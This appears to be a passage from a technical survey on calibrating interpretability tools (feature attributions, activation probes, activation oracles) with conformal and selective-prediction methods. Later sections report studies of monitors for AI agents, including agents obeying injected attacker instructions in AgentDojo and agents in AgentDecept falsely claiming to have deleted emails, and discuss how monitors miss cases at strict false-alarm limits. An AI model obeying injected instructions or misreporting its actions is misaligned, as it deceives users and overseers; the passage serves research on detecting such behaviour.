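These proofs also cover only one layer at a time. The researchers build each box from the paraphrases they ran, so a new paraphrase could produce activations outside it. To cover the whole model, they would have to show, starting from the input, that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even a complete proof would not show whether the features have the right labels, or whether the stand-in has any feature for the property the auditor cares about.

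### Constant explanations pass too

To show that stable features are not enough, Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in in which the same harmless features are active for every input. Its overlap is always 1, even if the model is unsafe. But the gap between this stand-in and the model would not be small, so they also bound that gap.

The stability rate has no such safeguard. If the bank's model refuses nearly every application, including mostly blank ones, a program that always highlights the first five words will have a stability rate close to 100%, even though any other set of words would also be sufficient for the refusal. Logic-based explanations avoid this particular failure because they drop every feature that the guarantee does not need, so the explanation would be empty if the model refused everyone.

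Anani and colleagues found explanations that were stable but uninformative. When they computed gradients and Guided Backpropagation at the last spatial layer of a standard image classifier, the maps were nearly constant grids with some of the highest shares of certified pixels. To test whether the highlights pointed at the right object, they put four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and generated an explanation for one class. The certified highlights from these two methods fell on the correct image about as often as expected by chance.

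A deletion test did not expose the problem either. Removing the certified pixels sharply reduced the model's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupted the predictions even though the grid did not mark the relevant parts of the image.

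## Calibration experiments with feature attributions

Experiments that calibrate a filter for attributions differ most in where the labels come from. To get these labels, researchers have compared attributions with slower, more accurate ones, asked people to rate them, and checked whether the highlighted features alone reproduce the model's prediction. Some of the methods have a finite-sample guarantee, which holds for a calibration set of limited size. Others only rank attributions by quality, which can be useful but doesn't limit the error rate.

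### Extra computation for doubtful attributions

Exact SHAP scores require running the model on every subset of the features, which means 4,096 runs for 12 features and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 58. To save time, researchers train a second network to predict the scores in a single step, but these fast attributions are sometimes badly wrong. In one restaurant review that a model classified as negative, the accurate scores highlighted "not amazing", but the fast ones highlighted "Better than" instead.

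Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, built an early filter for such failures. They tried two confidence scores. One measures how much 20 copies of the fast network, trained from different random starting points, disagree about an input. The other comes from a further network that learns to predict the fast attribution's squared error. With 1,000 calibration cases per dataset, they set the threshold so that a chosen share of attributions would pass. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the average squared error, measured against the accurate scores, fell on all four datasets:

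| Task | All fast attributions | Accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| Predicting how widely a news article is shared | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Classifying restaurant and business reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Detecting toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

On the two text tasks, the learned score selected attributions almost as well as sorting them by their true error would have. But the threshold fixes only the acceptance rate, so it doesn't guarantee that errors will stay as low as those measured. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for selective prediction, but its binomial bound does not cover squared errors. A bank that wanted to limit the error would have to add a method such as Learn then Test.

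When the filter rejects a fast attribution, the method doesn't discard it. It runs the model on a sample of feature subsets to get a second estimate, and reports

λ × fast attribution + (1 − λ) × sampled attribution

where the weight λ is fitted on calibration cases with similar confidence scores. On two of the datasets, the sampled attributions were worse than the fast ones, so simply replacing one with the other increased the error, while the weighted average reduced it. The cost is easy to plan. If sampling takes 100 runs and the bank can afford an average of 21 runs per application, it has to accept 80% of the fast attributions. For the reviews, extra computation on 20% of cases raised the average rank correlation with the accurate scores from 0.2 to more than 0.3.

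"Good" here means close to SHAP, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. A fast attribution could match SHAP exactly and still not show whether a little less debt would help the baker, because the rising and peaked models have the same SHAP score. The choice of error measure also matters, since some attributions in the experiments had a large squared error but ranked the features in nearly the right order.

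### Learning which attributions people reject

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) later used a different training label. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, they trained a filter called REX to predict whether an attribution is good by several standards at once. If REX predicts a poor attribution, the system withholds both the attribution and the model's prediction, and a person decides the case.

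REX is a simple classifier whose inputs are the attribution scores, a faithfulness test and a stability measure. The faithfulness test checks that the output changes when the features with nonzero scores change and stays the same when the other features change. The paper's stability measure is how well ten repeated runs of the attribution method agree on the same input. The threshold comes from either the share of cases that people have time to handle or the share of poor attributions in the training data. Neither choice bounds the selective risk.

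In the first experiments, the researchers simulated the human judgments on five datasets. An attribution counted as good if it met three conditions:

- It was not among the 10% least faithful.
- It was not among the 10% least stable.
- It agreed with more than half of a list of features that should or should not matter, which came from clinical guidelines, fairness rules or known biases in the data.

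REX's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on breast cancer data to 0.99 on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Rejecting cases with low prediction confidence, the usual approach in selective prediction, worked much worse. On sleep recordings, its AUROC was 0.24, compared with 0.77 for REX. A value that far below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident when its attribution was poor, so filtering by confidence would have kept the wrong cases.

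The highest of these results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated label can be calculated from the same numbers that REX receives. For COMPAS, the list of features that should not matter contains only sex and race, and an attribution fails if it gives any weight to either. REX only had to relearn this rule and two cutoffs.

The rule also conflicts with faithfulness. If a model relies on race, a faithful attribution has to give weight to race, and the rule then labels that attribution poor. In the baker's case, a filter trained on these labels might withhold the one attribution that correctly traced the decision to the word "temple". Sending such a case to a person is sensible, and the bank would probably want to. But an auditor who saw only the attributions that passed the filter would conclude that the model never used religion.

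Stradiotti and colleagues ran a harder test with human raters. The model estimated the probability that a soccer shot would result in a goal from five features, including the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. The researchers recruited 175 people who play and watch soccer, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 SHAP attributions. The raters judged on a five-point scale how consistent each attribution was with how they would explain the prediction. An attribution with an average rating below 3 counted as poor. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and attributions on which the raters strongly disagreed, 718 attributions remained.

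REX reached an AUROC of 0.64 on these, a statistically significant advantage over prediction confidence (0.46) and the best of the other methods (0.53). However, the raters were judging what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, because they could see the players and the prediction but not what the model had computed. The researchers had also removed attributions on which people disagreed, and a filter in use would have to handle attributions of that kind.

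An AUROC of 0.64 is also too low for most certificates. Suppose 30% of attributions are poor, and the confidence scores of good and poor attributions follow bell curves of equal width. A filter with this AUROC would have to withhold more than 98% of cases to reduce the share of poor attributions among the accepted ones to 10%. A filter with an AUROC of 0.90 would have to withhold about a third, and a perfect filter 22%.

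### Keeping enough of the image

A conformal method can put a range around each attribution score, but calibrating it requires accurate scores for past cases. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, point out that these are not always available, particularly for images. The ranges are also easy to misread. The software package Calibrated Explanations, which attaches uncertainty intervals to attributions, comes with a warning that its error level is not a guarantee for each interval. Even if each interval had a 90% chance of being right and errors were independent, an attribution with ten scores would have all its intervals right only about 35% of the time.

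Alkhatib and Lowry avoid the need for accurate scores by using the model's own prediction as the label. Their method turns an attribution into a set of pixels that should be enough to reproduce the prediction, which is a form of sufficiency. For a 95% target, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration image, keep only the highest-scoring pixels and replace the rest with a neutral value. Find the highest cutoff on the attribution score at which the model still gives its original answer, and record it.
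2. Choose a single cutoff low enough that about 95% of the recorded cutoffs are at least as high.
3. For a new image, keep every pixel whose attribution score reaches that cutoff.

A variant keeps or drops whole patches of similar neighboring pixels, which gives less fragmented pictures. The experiments used six image datasets, with between 936 and 3,188 calibration images each, and five attribution methods. The most efficient method was usually FastSHAP, a network that predicts SHAP scores in one step. With patches, it gave these results on photographs of ten kinds of animals:

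| Target | Average share of the image kept | Images with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 18% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 24% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 49% | 97.4% |

The results are slightly below the targets, but the shortfall was much larger when the method selected individual pixels on a dataset of dogs and cats, using the attribution method GradientSHAP. Only 78.7% of images kept their prediction at a 95% target. This was not due to bad luck in the calibration set, which had 3,188 images, or to the method being too selective, since it kept 88% of the pixels on average.

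The likely reason is a gap in the proof, which assumes that a sufficient set of pixels stays sufficient when more are added. Added pixels can change the prediction. Suppose a dog's snout alone is enough for the model to answer "dog", the snout with a strip of grass makes it answer "sheep", and the whole picture gives "dog" again. Step 1 records the cutoff that keeps only the snout. If the common cutoff is lower and also keeps the grass, the model answers "sheep" even though the set includes the snout. The rank argument ensures only that the kept pixels include the image's own smallest sufficient set about 95% of the time. If that held for the dogs and cats, at least 16% of the images must have lost their prediction because of extra pixels.

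Conformal risk control has the same problem with losses that can rise as well as fall, and the repair used there should also work here. In step 1, the method would record the highest cutoff for which that cutoff and every lower one preserve the prediction. The 95% guarantee would then follow from the rank argument, but the sets would be larger.

Meeting the target doesn't show that an attribution is informative either. With the attribution method KernelSHAP and patches, 95.7% of the animal images kept their prediction. The sets covered 94.5% of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. That is the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so the method must have kept nearly the whole image about 94.5% of the time and almost nothing otherwise. This is like returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Alkhatib and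 Lowry acknowledge that random attribution scores could similarly meet the target by keeping very large sets.

The guarantee therefore concerns fidelity to the prediction and would not show that the model used the kept pixels when given the whole image. In the loan example, "temple" mattered more on its own than in the full letter.

An auditor also hardly needs a long-run rate for this property. Running the model once more on only the kept pixels shows whether the prediction for a given image stays the same. With about a hundred runs, the auditor could repeat the search in step 1 and find the smallest sufficient set for that image. The conformal step mainly saves computation, and would be more useful for a label that is impractical to compute for every case.

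### Models that explain themselves through concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is a step in the computation. The first part of the model scores a list of named concepts, such as "stripes", and the second part chooses the answer from those scores alone. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-Explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed conformal sets for both parts.

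Their conformal score adds up the differences between the predicted and true concept scores, with an optional lower weight for concepts that the model ranks low. Suppose the model gives a picture 0.9 for "stripes", 0.7 for "hooves" and 0.2 for "trunk", and the picture shows stripes and hooves but no trunk. With equal weights, the conformal score is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. The method sets a threshold using calibration pictures with known concepts. The set for a new picture contains every combination of concepts whose total difference from the prediction is within that threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.8 allows only the correct combination, while a threshold of 1.1 also allows "stripes" without "hooves", which scores 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.0.

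If the calibration pictures and the new one are exchangeable, the set contains the true combination at the chosen rate. Qian and colleagues then build a set of answers that reflects this uncertainty. For each possible answer, such as "zebra", they search for concept scores within the threshold that would make the second part of the model give it, and include the answer if they find any. The search uses the same kind of optimization as an adversarial attack, so it can miss scores that exist and wrongly leave out an answer.

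This finite-sample guarantee concerns the accuracy of the concepts, because it bounds how often the set misses what is in the picture. The link from concepts to answer is faithful by design, because the second part of the model receives only the concept scores. Those scores may still carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, as in Steerling-8B, and a guarantee calibrated on concept labels would not detect that. The method also requires people to label the concepts in every calibration picture. Alkhatib and Lowry's approach, a year later, needs no such labels, but it lacks the guarantee about named concepts.

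### When the explanation algorithm chooses the input

All of these guarantees assume that the new case could have been one of the calibration cases. Many explanation methods break this assumption because they create their own inputs. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a small change that would reverse the decision, such as reducing debt payments from 43% of income to 35%. An algorithm finds the altered application by searching, so it does not come from any applicant.

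*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied the use of conformal prediction in the search. The obvious approach is to look for the nearest altered application whose conformal set contains only the desired answer, such as "will repay". This is meant to make the applicant a good borrower in fact, rather than only change the model's prediction.

No one can check this for an invented applicant, so they ran a simulation with real ones. For each starting case, they picked the nearest real test case whose set contained only the desired answer, and checked whether that answer was true. With a 90% target, the ordinary conformal method gave these results, averaged over two runs:

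| Data and model | Coverage on all test cases | Coverage on the chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| California housing, neural network | 92% | 71% |
| California housing, random forest | 94% | 53% |
| German credit, neural network | 88% | 56% |
| German credit, random forest | 92% | 56% |

Overall coverage was close to the target in every row, but coverage on the cases the search would favor was 19 to 37 percentage points below it. Raising the target to 99% did not solve the problem, as the neural network for German credit then had 100% coverage overall and 43% on the favored cases. The individual figures are rough because there were only two runs, but the gap appears in both datasets and with both types of model.

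The search causes the gap in two ways. It accepts only sets with a single answer, which have a higher error rate than sets overall. It also favors the nearest acceptable case, which tends to lie close to the boundary between the two decisions, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

CONFEX tries to close the gap with local thresholds. It divides the calibration cases into small boxes of similar cases, computes a threshold for each box, and rejects any point too far from the middle of its box. Coverage depended heavily on the size of the boxes. For the neural network on German credit, coverage on the chosen cases was 100% when the maximum box width was 0.1 times the typical distance between two applicants, and 97.5% at 0.2 times. It fell to 38.5% at 0.3, and to 25% at 0.4, far worse than with no boxes. On the housing data, only the two smallest sizes met the target.

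Small boxes contain few calibration cases, so most sets include both answers and the search has to go further to find one that doesn't. In the housing data, the counterfactuals with the smallest boxes were about seven times as far from the starting case as those from the ordinary conformal method, although they resembled real cases more closely. With a 99% target and small boxes, no test case had a set with a single answer.

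Even then, the guarantee is an average over the real cases in a box, while the search picks one point inside it. If the model is unreliable in one corner of the box, the search may end up there. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore describe the protection for individual points as approximate.

The same difficulty can arise with attributions because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of the input. A conformal set calibrated on complete letters has no guaranteed coverage for a letter with half its words missing. The difficulty also arises if the bank generates ten attributions for each refusal and releases the one with the highest confidence score. Choosing the highest score favors attributions whose scores are too high, so a threshold calibrated on single attributions would let through too many unfaithful ones.

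A simple remedy for attributions is to include the whole procedure in the calibration. If the bank also generates ten attributions for each calibration case and labels the highest-scoring one, the calibration cases and the new case have gone through the same steps and remain exchangeable. Conformal explainers already work this way, because they search for a sufficient set in every calibration image and take the label from the model. The remedy is not available for CONFEX, because it would require knowing whether an applicant who never existed would have repaid the loan.

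## Calibration experiments with probe readouts

Probes are easier to calibrate than attributions because their training examples already have labels, and researchers can set some of these examples aside for calibration. Researchers have calibrated probes for facts about the text, such as an applicant's religion, and for things the model later does, such as refusing a request.

### From activations to a score

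A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

In an example with only two activations, the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.8, and the constant is −0.2. The score is 3 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2. A score of zero marks the boundary between the probe's two answers, and the further the score is from zero, the further the text is from that boundary. Researchers usually convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 0.88 here.

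Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) warn in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that forcing a score into the range from 0 to 1 does not calibrate it. A readout of 0.88 is therefore not necessarily a probability. A readout of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate the two classes.

After calibration, either a conformal method turns the probe's score into a set of labels, or a monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Both uses require a single score for a long text, but the model has separate activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Common choices are the last token's score, the average across tokens and the maximum.

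### Predicting what the model will do

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict what a model was about to do. Labels for this task are easy to get because they come from the model's subsequent output, so no one has to judge whether an explanation was faithful.

Ashok and May's main probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On questions with two possible answers, the probe predicted which one the model would choose after reasoning in writing. If the probe was confident enough, the system used its prediction and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise the model answered as usual. They aimed for predictions that match the model's behavior at least 90% of the time.

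On eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes accepted 37% of questions on average. The results for other behaviors varied widely:

| Predicted behavior | Acceptance rate | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions, dataset 1 | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions, dataset 2 | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing malicious requests | 83% | over 90% |
| Breaking a required data format (JSON) | over 8% on two datasets, zero on a third | at least 84% |

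Across 27 text classification datasets, the shortcut reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy rose on several datasets and never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Ashok and May found that the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway, so its mistakes had little effect on accuracy.

The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. Reading the activations later may help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe after the model had written out its reasoning. When the system kept the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by surface features alone. The 614 answers in the test came from only 201 questions, so there were fewer than 614 independent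 cases.

### The threshold behind the 90%

Ashok and May write that their probes predict only when there is a "provable guarantee" on the error. They cite the theorem for split conformal prediction, which applies to sets of labels and holds on average over all cases. Their system instead uses the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted validation cases were correct, and the theorem does not apply to a threshold chosen this way.

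The rule treats an observed rate as if it were the true one. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 validation cases and 30 of the predictions are wrong. The observed precision is exactly 90%, so the threshold passes, but the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 13%. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the probe could make at most 21 errors in 300, an observed precision of 93%, for that limit to be 10%. The search increases the risk of certifying a bad threshold because it keeps the most lenient one that passes, which may have passed by luck.

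The 84% on the data-format task is below the 90% target, which is unsurprising when so few cases pass the filter. With 10,000 accepted cases and a 10% observed error rate, the upper limit would be only about 10.5%. The missing correction therefore probably matters little on Ashok and May's larger datasets, at least where the acceptance rate was high.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the correction by calculating an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers and requiring that bound to meet the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which uses a probe as one of its signals, still follows the older practice of picking the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate is within the target.

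### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built conformal sets for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. Most earlier truth probes classified every statement as true or false, including statements about things the model had never encountered. The new method adds a third label, "neither".

The researchers invented names to get examples for the third label. No model could have learned whether "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true or false. They made similar statements about medicines and word meanings, and combined the invented statements with true and false ones in three datasets. The method trains one probe for each label, looks for the few tokens in the statement that carry the signal, and converts the three scores into probabilities. The conformal step then turns these probabilities into a set of labels.

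Suppose the probabilities for a statement are 0.70 for "true", 0.20 for "false" and 0.10 for "neither", and the conformal score is one minus the probability of the label. With a threshold of 0.75, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25, which is only "true". A threshold of 0.85 would add "false", and a threshold of 0.25 would leave the set empty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set as a sign that the statement is too unusual to classify.

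They tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It classified statements more accurately than the older probes, including when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. They also added a conformal step to the two-answer probes, counting a statement as "neither" unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. These probes still often confidently labeled statements about invented cities as true or false. Their training data had included no such statements, so the probes had not learned to give them unusual scores.

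The main results are correlations between predicted and correct labels, not measured coverage rates. The support for coverage therefore comes from the theorem, which requires the new statement to be exchangeable with the calibration statements, so calibrating on statements about cities gives no guarantee for statements about medicines.

Even with perfect coverage, the labels may not match what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, and a 90% guarantee would concern that fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may have learned nothing about Bissau, in which case "neither" would describe its knowledge better. Researchers can look up where Bissau is, but they have no comparable record of what the model knows. The invented names avoid this problem only for the "neither" label.

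### High AUROC, few detections

A set is useful to an auditor who is reading one file, but a bank that screens thousands of refusals needs an alarm, and it can handle only a limited number of false ones. On each of four tasks, Gao tested alarms that used a text monitor, an activation monitor or a combination of the two. The thresholds were meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The goal, set in advance, was to detect at least 80% of the target cases at both limits.

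The combined monitors gave these results, with the false-alarm rate in the test in brackets:

| What the monitor predicts | Negative calibration cases | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a situation is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey an attacker | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
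| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of them reached the goal. The high-stakes monitor fell short partly because its calibration set was small. With 69 negative cases, the only threshold that could be certified at 5% was the highest score among them, which turned out to be much stricter than necessary. A larger calibration set would probably allow a lower threshold and more detections.

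The refusal task had 372 negative cases, so there was less to gain. When Gao dropped the confidence requirement and aimed for an ordinary 5% rate, the activation monitor still detected only 75% of refusals. The remaining refusals had scores too similar to those of the highest-scoring negative cases, and more calibration data would not change that.

At the 5% limit, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes situations and from 61% to 72% for refusals. The model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text monitor could in principle work out anything a probe can read from them. Activations help in practice because the model has already done much of that computation.

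AUROC hides these problems because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while the threshold for a strict false-alarm limit depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless cases and some harmful ones. Eight of the harmless cases score above every harmful one, and the other 92 score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, but at any false-alarm limit below 8% the monitor detects none of the harmful cases.

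The third task gave a similar result. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads emails, messages and other data that may contain an attacker's instructions. The monitor used the agent's activations from just after the agent received such an instruction to predict whether it would comply. One version averaged the activations over the whole prompt and had an AUROC of 0.92. But at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and at the 10% limit it detected 4.

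This comparison mixes two units, since the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for cases with up to ten attempts each. The sample of 38 harmful cases was also below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. But if the cases were independent, zero detections would still rule out a true detection rate above about 9%. Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token of the prompt, detected 2 of the 38.

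Training a probe to maximize AUROC may even be counterproductive. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, Gao trained a probe specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. But a version designed for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### Ten chances for a false alarm

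A dataset for testing a monitor usually has one row for each message, action or attempt, while people deal with a false alarm once per task. If each row has a false-alarm rate p and the rows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n rows is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is how a 5% rate per attempt becomes about 40% over ten attempts and 64% over 20. To keep the rate at 5% for a ten-row task, the bank would need a rate of about 0.5% per row.

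The rows of one task are rarely independent. The chance that at least one of a task's ten rows raises the alarm is 5% if all ten always raise it together and 50% if no two ever do. The rate per row is 5% in both cases, so measuring it on more rows cannot show which case applies.

Gao avoids the problem by taking the highest score among the harmless rows of each calibration task and setting the threshold from those maximums. The rows within a task can then depend on each other in any way, but the tasks must be independent. A similar change helped *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. It missed its false-alarm target when calibrated on separate time windows. When calibrated on each machine's whole history, it flagged an average of 2.1% to 3.4% of a healthy machine's windows in simulations, against a limit of 5%.

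Counting tasks instead of rows can shrink a dataset drastically. In Gao's browser task, the test data contained 2,237 rows but only 28 independent task templates with harmless behavior. The calibration set had 23, too few for even a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which is misleading on its own.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report results that need the same care. They gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure, such as a search quota that runs out, and checked whether the agents' reports matched what they had done. One agent claimed to have deleted a batch of emails when it had deleted none. A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 and these detection rates:

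| False-alarm limit per turn | False reports detected, out of 37 | Chance of a false alarm in 16 independent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 56% |

The last column applies the formula above to the average length of a run in the benchmark. Detection is counted per run but false alarms are counted per turn, so the 100% detection rate in the bottom row could come with a false alarm in more than half of the honest runs. The real share is probably lower, because turns in the same run tend to have similar scores.

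### A 10% limit that became 20%

On the AgentDojo task, Gao had enough calibration cases to set a threshold. The activation monitor's threshold for the 10% limit had an upper confidence bound of 8.9%. In the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). The text monitor and the combined monitor each raised 15 (20.0%).

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the false alarms. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2%, even allowing for an unlucky threshold. Both sets used the same agent, probe and threshold, but different user tasks. Some cases also shared a user task, so the 100 calibration cases may have amounted to fewer than 100 independent ones.

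False alarms may also be concentrated in one kind of work. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2 of the 75 cases (2.7%). Both involved the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. A company that used the agent mainly for Slack would have had a much higher false alarm rate than the average.

The number of attempts per task mattered too. When Gao recalibrated for a single attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts counted. So a threshold for agents that retry a task up to ten times can't simply be reused for agents that try once.

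### Few harmful examples

A limit on false alarms requires only harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. Harmful cases are scarce, but they are needed to estimate the monitor's detection rate. With 21 detections among 37 false reports, as in *AgentDecept*, a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 40% to 73%. By the same formula used for false alarms, the bank would need to detect all of at least 29 independent harmful refusals to certify a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

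Zhang and colleagues had the most trouble with omissions and evasive wording. They had so few real examples of these that they generated artificial ones to train on. When they combined the probes for all three kinds of deception, detection at the 2% limit was 36%, compared with 57% for false claims alone.

Probes can be trained successfully with few harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or hundreds to thousands of them. For the five best types of probe, the additional negatives increased AUROC by about 0.05 on average. They also raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty.

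They also had a language model write more spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated messages.

These results concern training rather than certification. Tyagi and Heimersheim deliberately held out no validation examples, reasoning that someone with three examples of misbehavior could not spare any. They measured detection at a 1% rate on the test data, so their results do not show that a threshold set in advance would achieve that rate. They also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model.

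Probes can do much better under a strict false-alarm limit when labels are plentiful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labeled passages from conversations about hacking and computer security. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Counting false alarms by whole conversation makes this limit stricter. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text detected 72.7%. The probe differed from Gao's in both design and training data, so the million labels may not explain all of the improvement.

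### Encoding a property and using it

Suppose the bank overcomes all of these difficulties and uses independent applications to certify that its "religious minority" probe has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of at least 90%. If a quarter of applicants belong to a religious minority, at least about 86% of those the probe flags should belong to one. As long as the baker's application resembles the calibration data, the auditor can then be fairly confident that the flag in her file is correct, but the refusal could still have depended entirely on her debt.

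It also matters which model's activations the probe reads. In the *AgentDecept* probe test, Gemini models produced the runs, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The readout may be a good sign that a report is false, but it does not measure anything inside the agent that wrote the report. Even a probe on the agent itself might miss a false report that the agent believed to be true.

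Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered with their truth probes and checked whether this affected the probability of a statement's correct ending more than that of a random ending. Their own probe had the largest effect, but an older probe had nearly the same effect even though it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly to new topics. How well a probe classified statements was therefore an unreliable guide to how much its direction influenced the output.

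Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the type of probe that best detected the behavior on unfamiliar data was not the type that steered it best. The best layers could also differ. For sycophancy, detection worked best at layer 19 of 32, and steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

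Steering results also depend on which output researchers measure. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model toward deception on unfamiliar data, its yes-or-no judgments of whether a transcript was deceptive shifted, but its own replies became barely more deceptive. The relevant output in the baker's case is the refusal, so the auditor would have to weaken the "religious minority" direction while the model processes her application and check whether it still refuses the loan.

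## Calibration experiments with descriptions of a model's internals

A probe tests for a single property, which researchers have to choose before training the probe. A description in words is more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, and researchers now train language models to produce such descriptions from another model's activations. The descriptions sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, so filtering out the wrong ones requires a separate confidence score.

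### Guessing a secret word from activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five confidence scores on four oracles, built from open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They used a task that Karvonen and colleagues had devised in 2025. A model learns to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never to write it, and the oracle has to find the word:

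1. Send the model a message such as "Hint me", and record its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with ten placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. At an early layer of the oracle, add each recorded activation h to the oracle's own activation r at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length: r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖.
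4. Let the oracle answer.

An oracle might reconstruct the text behind the activations without revealing anything about how the model processed it. If an oracle mentioned religion in the baker's case, it could just have recovered the word "temple" from her letter. Recovering the text is not enough in this task because the secret word never appears in it. The task also has exact labels, which are rare for explanations.

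Each method had 6,000 samples per oracle, from 20 secret words, 100 messages and three questions. The table gives the range across the four oracles. Torrielli and colleagues calculated the calibration error by sorting the answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Confidence score | How it works | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probability the oracle gives to the word it writes | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
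| Agreement | The share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Written number | The oracle writes its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Label probability | The probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Listed candidates | The oracle scores all 20 words, and the top word's share of the probability is the confidence | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

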